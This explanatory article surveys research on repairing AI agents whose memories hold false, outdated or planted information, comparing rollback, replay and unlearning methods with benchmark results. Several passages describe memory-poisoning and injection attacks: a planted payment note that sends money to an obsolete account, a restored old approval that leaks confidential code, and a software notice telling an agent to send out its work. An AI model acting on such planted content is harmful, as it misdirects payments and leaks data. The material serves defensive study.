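A safer method is to keep the record of external effects outside the checkpoint, so that a restore doesn't erase it. After a crash, Cordon checks this record and resends a message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the record is unclear, Cordon leaves the case for a person or a compensating action. Some messages may therefore go out late, but a delay usually does less harm than a duplicate payment.

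Restoring only part of an agent's state can also leave it with conclusions that are no longer true. An agent may fix a file, test it and note that the test passed. If its owner then restores the old file but keeps the conversation, the agent still has a note that the file works. Wu and colleagues warn that this can happen when a system restores files and conversation separately. Cline lets users restore the two separately, and Hermes removes only the latest turn of the conversation even if it restores much older files.

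Repeated effects could also cause problems when the company corrects the wrong price. If the company restores the billing agent and reruns its task with the price of 5, the agent will email a correct invoice for 100. Unless the agent also has a record of the first email, it won't cancel the invoice for 1,000, and the customer may pay both.

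## Repairing an AI agent's memory and the work built on it

Correcting the price database would not correct the pricing agent's notes. Many agents save notes during one task and read them at the start of the next. If the pricing agent saved "this part costs 50", it may read the note next month and raise the price again. It may also have copied the figure into a summary or a plan, and those copies remain when someone deletes the note.

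An attacker can plant such a note. *MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's onboarding document with a payment instruction that is valid only until 30 June. The agent reads the document in May and saves the payment details without the end date. On 13 July it follows the saved note and pays an obsolete account. The researchers tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended harm in 50.3%.

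### Why deleting the note is not enough

Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, measured what remains after a deletion. They gave agents a piece of information, had them use it in answers, summaries and plans, and then tried several ways of making them forget it. When the researchers deleted the saved record, the agents still revealed the information in 86% to 100% of sessions, depending on the set of tests, which was the same as when nothing was deleted. Telling the agents to forget worked better when the researchers asked a single question, but when they tried six kinds of question, at least one drew out the information in every session.

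The information can also affect an agent's choices without appearing in its answers. In another test, a user withdrew a preference against one of two similar providers, and the agent then had to choose between them. Agents that had never received the preference chose the other provider in 32% of trials. After the researchers deleted the saved preference, agents chose the other provider every time. When the researchers removed the original message but left the agent's own summaries, agents did so in 80% of trials. No agent mentioned the preference, so a search of their answers would not have revealed its effect.

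### Tracing a false memory to the actions it influenced

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dependency-guided rollback repair. The method starts from a failed task and a list of the faulty memories, which a person or another tool has to supply.

In one of their cases, a customer-support agent has a correct note that an order has shipped and that the refund window is 30 days. When the agent updates the note, it changes 30 to 45, and it later gives a customer the wrong figure. The repair has five stages:

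1. **Build a graph.** The agent's software records which memories, tool results and earlier conclusions each step used, and which memories it wrote. These records form a memory-to-action graph, which is an action history graph for an agent. A step doesn't count as dependent on another merely because it came later.
2. **Trace the effects.** The repair program finds the step that wrote the faulty note and follows the links forward. In this case it reaches 21 items, including five memories, four conclusions and four answers.
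3. **Spare work with other support.** A conclusion can stay if the agent also based it on a memory or tool result outside the affected set. The program applies a similar test to memories, and here it keeps four that the agent wrote later.
4. **Plan the repair.** The program deletes the faulty note and picks out the affected steps that could have influenced the final answer. It can also quarantine other memories, which keeps them for an audit but stops the agent from using them.
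5. **Replay selectively.** The model repeats the chosen steps in their original order, using the repaired memory. It writes a new note with the 30-day window and gives the right answer.

Sometimes the replay has to include a tool call. In one shopping case, a false memory raised a shop's price from $63.99 to $88.67, so the agent recommended another shop that charged $66.95. The repair reran the price comparison and found the cheaper shop. All the other methods tested failed this case.

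The third stage is lenient because it keeps work that has even one sound source. If a sound memory supports a travel plan's destination but not its budget, the program keeps the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. The quarantine rule is also narrow, because it checks only for a number, date, identifier or status that appears in the faulty memory but in no clean one. A later note that gave only an invoice total calculated from a false price would therefore stay in use.

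The repair covers only the agent's own records. If the support agent has already promised the customer 45 days, the customer still has that promise. Replaying a tool that changes something outside the agent's records requires a way to reset or compensate for its effects.

### How well the repair lasts

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faulty memories included entries with planted errors, outdated entries, entries belonging to another user, and faulty summaries. Every method used GPT-4o and received the list of faulty memories. The table leaves out a sixth alternative, doing nothing, which corrected no answers. Its last row shows a variant that repeats nearly every step. "Error returned" is the share of corrected cases that failed again when a fresh agent received the repaired memory and the same request.

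| Method | Answer corrected | Error returned | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Audit the memory for suspicious entries | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Repair the steps but not the memory | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
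| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided repair, full replay | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers among the competing methods, but more than a quarter of its corrections did not last. Combining the first two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of cases that were right both times: about 63% for dependency-guided repair, 68% for repair planned by a language model, and 78% for full replay. The order of the first two methods depends on the model, however. They were almost equal with Gemini-3.6-Flash, and dependency-guided repair was clearly ahead with Qwen3.6-27B.

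Out-of-date memories caused most of the returning errors. The method at first corrected 94% of the answers these memories had made wrong, but the error came back in 78% of them. This is probably because these cases also lacked the newer memory that should have replaced the old one, so deleting the old one left nothing in its place. The method corrected only 81% of planted errors, which are closer to an attack, but none of the corrected ones returned. In a separate set of 50 cases, most with several planted errors, it corrected 68%, compared with 54% for the next best method.

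These tests provide little evidence about the program's handling of derived memories, because it kept 141 of the 143 it examined in the main test and quarantined none. The results therefore mainly reflect deleting memories already known to be faulty and repeating the steps that wrote them.

### Returning to the moment the information entered

Yao and colleagues' own method, execution-state unlearning, is designed to put the agent in the state it would have reached if it had never received the unwanted item, which is the usual goal of selective recovery. The method does not check which later conclusions have other support.

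1. The software uses its record of dependencies to find the step at which the item first entered.
2. It restores the last checkpoint before that step. This is cheap for the model's working data, because the model stores its intermediate results in the order in which it read the text. The software only has to cut off the end.
3. It removes the item and repeats the later steps with the same user messages and other inputs.
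4. It runs tools that have real effects in a simulated mode and matches their calls to the originals, so that a payment doesn't go out twice.

The argument that this gives the right state is short. Let R(t) be the agent's state after step t, and o(t) the message or tool result it receives at that step. The next state depends only on the previous state and the new input:

R(t) = F(R(t − 1), o(t))

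Before the item enters, the real agent is in the same state as an agent that never saw it. The replay starts from that state and gives the real agent the inputs the other agent would have received, so the two must match at every later step.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The model always produces the same output from the same state and input, or its random choices are fixed.
- Apart from the removed item, the later inputs are the ones the agent would have received anyway.
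- The agent caused no lasting external effects after the item entered.

The second assumption often fails when people are involved. Suppose an agent quotes a customer a price of 50 and the customer complains. If the agent quotes a different price in the replay, it would still receive the complaint about 50. Yao and colleagues say their result does not cover human messages that would have been different in the replay. The third assumption excludes actions such as emailing an invoice that has already reached the customer. The simulated mode prevents the replay from sending the email again but cannot undo the first one.

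If the item entered at step τ of a session with T steps, the method repeats T − τ + 1 steps. For example, if the item entered at step 81 of 100, it repeats 20 steps. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any exact method must repeat at least that many steps unless it can show which later results didn't use the item.

In 280 test sessions, neither the method nor a complete restart revealed the item. The method reprocessed an average of 133 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 1,235 for a complete restart and 202 for a restart that reused stored working data. The method reprocessed fewer tokens than the restart with stored data because half the later turns were unrelated to the item and the software could identify them. When every later turn depended on the item, both reprocessed the same number of tokens.

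### Keeping later work or giving it up

Yao and colleagues' method treats everything after the entry point as affected because it all shares one context. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can keep later work if the agent's task consists of separate steps with recorded inputs.

REVISE is designed for users who change a request while agents are still working on it. If a user lowers the budget for a trip, REVISE cancels or repeats the hotel search, which used the budget, and any work that depends on the search. It keeps a visa check that used only the destination, even if the check ran after the search. Before releasing any result, REVISE checks again that no later change affected the data used to produce it.

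In a ten-step test workflow, REVISE made 4.4 model calls on average, compared with 7.8 for repeating everything from the first affected step and 10 for a full restart. REVISE saves less work when its records are incomplete. In another test, it repeated 50% of the work with complete records, 82% with half of them, and all of it with none. Missing records therefore make recovery slower, but they don't cause REVISE to keep work it can't verify.

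Many changes of request leave little existing work to save. Qi and colleagues examined 20 such changes in real coding sessions, and only six seemed to leave a separate branch of work untouched. They chose the sessions for variety, so the proportion may not be typical. They did not test REVISE on false memories. A company could treat the removal of a false note as a change of request, but it would need records going back to when the agent wrote the note.

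*ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes repair simpler by giving up later work. It protects an agent's instructions, tool descriptions, conversation and selected notes. After each request, the system saves an encrypted copy and stores a fingerprint of it on separate protected machines. Before the next request, it checks that the agent's current state matches the latest fingerprint.

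This check blocks an attack that itself uses rollback. In one test, an old note approved an outside company to review confidential code, and a newer note withdrew the approval. The attacker restored the old note, which contained nothing malicious, and a digital signature on it would still have been valid. Five other defences let the code leak in at least seven of ten trials, while ElephantAgent prevented the leak in all ten.

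The check doesn't stop an attack that arrives through normal use, so the system also offers recovery. In ten trials, an outside service added an instruction to a software notice for the agent to include its current work in its next request. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then examined the saved history. In all ten trials, it correctly identified the third of five steps as the point of entry, and ElephantAgent returned to the second step. The model raised no false alarms in ten clean sessions. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds, including 1.61 seconds to verify the protected machines. The language model's examination presumably took extra time.

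A perfect score on one kind of attack in five-step sessions is limited evidence that recovery would work for an agent that has run for months. Recovery also discards every legitimate update made after the checkpoint, so the user has to enter those again. Jin and colleagues add that more work is lost if the bad content entered long before anyone noticed it.

| Design | What it repeats | Later work it keeps |
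|---|---|---|
| Dependency-guided repair | Affected steps that the final answer may need | Steps and memories with another source |
| Execution-state unlearning | Everything after the item entered | Users' messages and tool results |
| REVISE | Steps that used the changed data | All other steps, including later ones |
| ElephantAgent | Nothing | None |

### Whether good memories survive

MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues' set of tests, checks repair when nobody gives the agent a list of faulty memories. After an attack has planted something, the researchers ask the agent to clean its memory, using the same neutral request each time. They then make two checks:

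- The removal check passes if the harmful content is gone or no longer has any force.
- The preservation check passes only if the meaning of every required good memory is still there. Losing one is a failure.

On average, 86.3% of the poisoned cases passed the removal check, 62.5% passed the preservation check, and 56.1% passed both. In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the harmful content but also lost something good. In about 6%, it kept the good memories but left the harmful one in place. Checking only for removal would have missed most of the failed repairs.

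Dependency-guided repair kept every good memory in its main test, but the faulty memories were identified in advance. The MemSecBench agents had to identify them themselves, which may explain much of the difference.

The success of repairs also depended heavily on the software around the model. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, 93% of repairs passed both checks when the agent ran on OpenClaw, compared with 24% when it ran on Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination, so small differences between systems may be due to chance, but one this large probably isn't.

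### When the model answers differently the second time

All these repairs except ElephantAgent's have a model redo some of its work, and the model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose the billing agent originally chose one of two equally good couriers, and the rerun chooses the other. The wrong price may have influenced the first choice, or the model's answer may have varied by chance. If the repair program accepts the new choice, it may have to redo everything that relied on the old one, including arrangements people have made.

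Most of the tests reduced this problem by design. Both Wang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues set the model's temperature (how random its word choices are) to zero. Wang and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much a second repair would differ from the first.

Yao and colleagues tested their method with more randomness. When they gave the repaired agent and a fully restarted one the same random numbers, the two produced identical text in all 450 comparisons. With different random numbers, they detected no difference in the agents' general behaviour, but they caution that this does not prove there is none.

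These comparisons show that the repaired agent behaves like one that never saw the unwanted item, but it may not repeat its own earlier choices. Removing even one sentence changes the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words, so the same random numbers may produce a different answer. Some models, including Gemini-3.6-Flash, which Wang and colleagues tested, don't let users fix the random numbers.

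**Reusing recorded outputs.** A repair can avoid some of the randomness by keeping the recorded output of any step whose inputs have not changed, as Retro does for ordinary programs. REVISE shows that this works for agents when steps are separate and the record is complete. Reuse can't help with a step that used the false memory, because that step's output is in doubt. Keeping too many outputs can also preserve the damage. In Wang and colleagues' tests, repeating nearly every step reduced the share of returning errors from 26.6% to 7.1%, but took about four times as many model calls. It corrected only two fewer answers out of 150, so the extra rerunning did little harm at temperature zero.

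**Comparing meaning.** If two outputs mean the same thing, the repair program could ignore differences in wording and leave later work alone. He and Yu (2026), in *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, propose a rule of this kind for several agents that run the same system. Two agents' states, A and B, are compatible if

d(E(A), E(B)) ≤ ε

where E extracts the practical meaning of a state, d measures how far apart two meanings are, and ε is the largest acceptable difference. For an invoice, E could extract the customer, the items and the total. Two differently worded invoices for 100 would then match, while invoices for 100 and 1,000 would not.

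This is harder for plans and preferences, which have no fixed fields. A language model could compare them, but the evidence on such judges is mixed. In MemSecBench, the judge model agreed with two human annotators on 90.6% and 91.8% of verdicts. If a repair needed ten comparisons, each with an independent 91% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 39% of the time. Yao and colleagues dropped a language-model judge from their tests because it reported leaks in 34% of cases where the agent had never seen the information. He and Yu note that such checkers can approve an unsafe action or reject a safe one. They tested their proposal only in simulation.

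Comparing meaning also can't settle the choice of courier. The two choices really are different, even though both are acceptable.

A person could decide which differences matter, but none of these studies measured how well people do this. Two annotators labelled 500 records for MemSecBench, but only to check the judge model. In ElephantAgent's recovery tests, a language model did the searching rather than a person. Reviewers would also need a good record to work from because, as Yao and colleagues point out, users often never see the harmful text an agent has read.

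The reviewer might also have too much to read. One wrong refund window affected 21 items in a short support session, which a person could check in a few minutes, but a false note that an agent has used for weeks might affect thousands. The company could limit the review to cases where the rerun would change something that other people had already relied on, such as the choice of courier. In that case, the reviewer could keep the original courier, since it was as good as the new one and nobody would have to change their arrangements.
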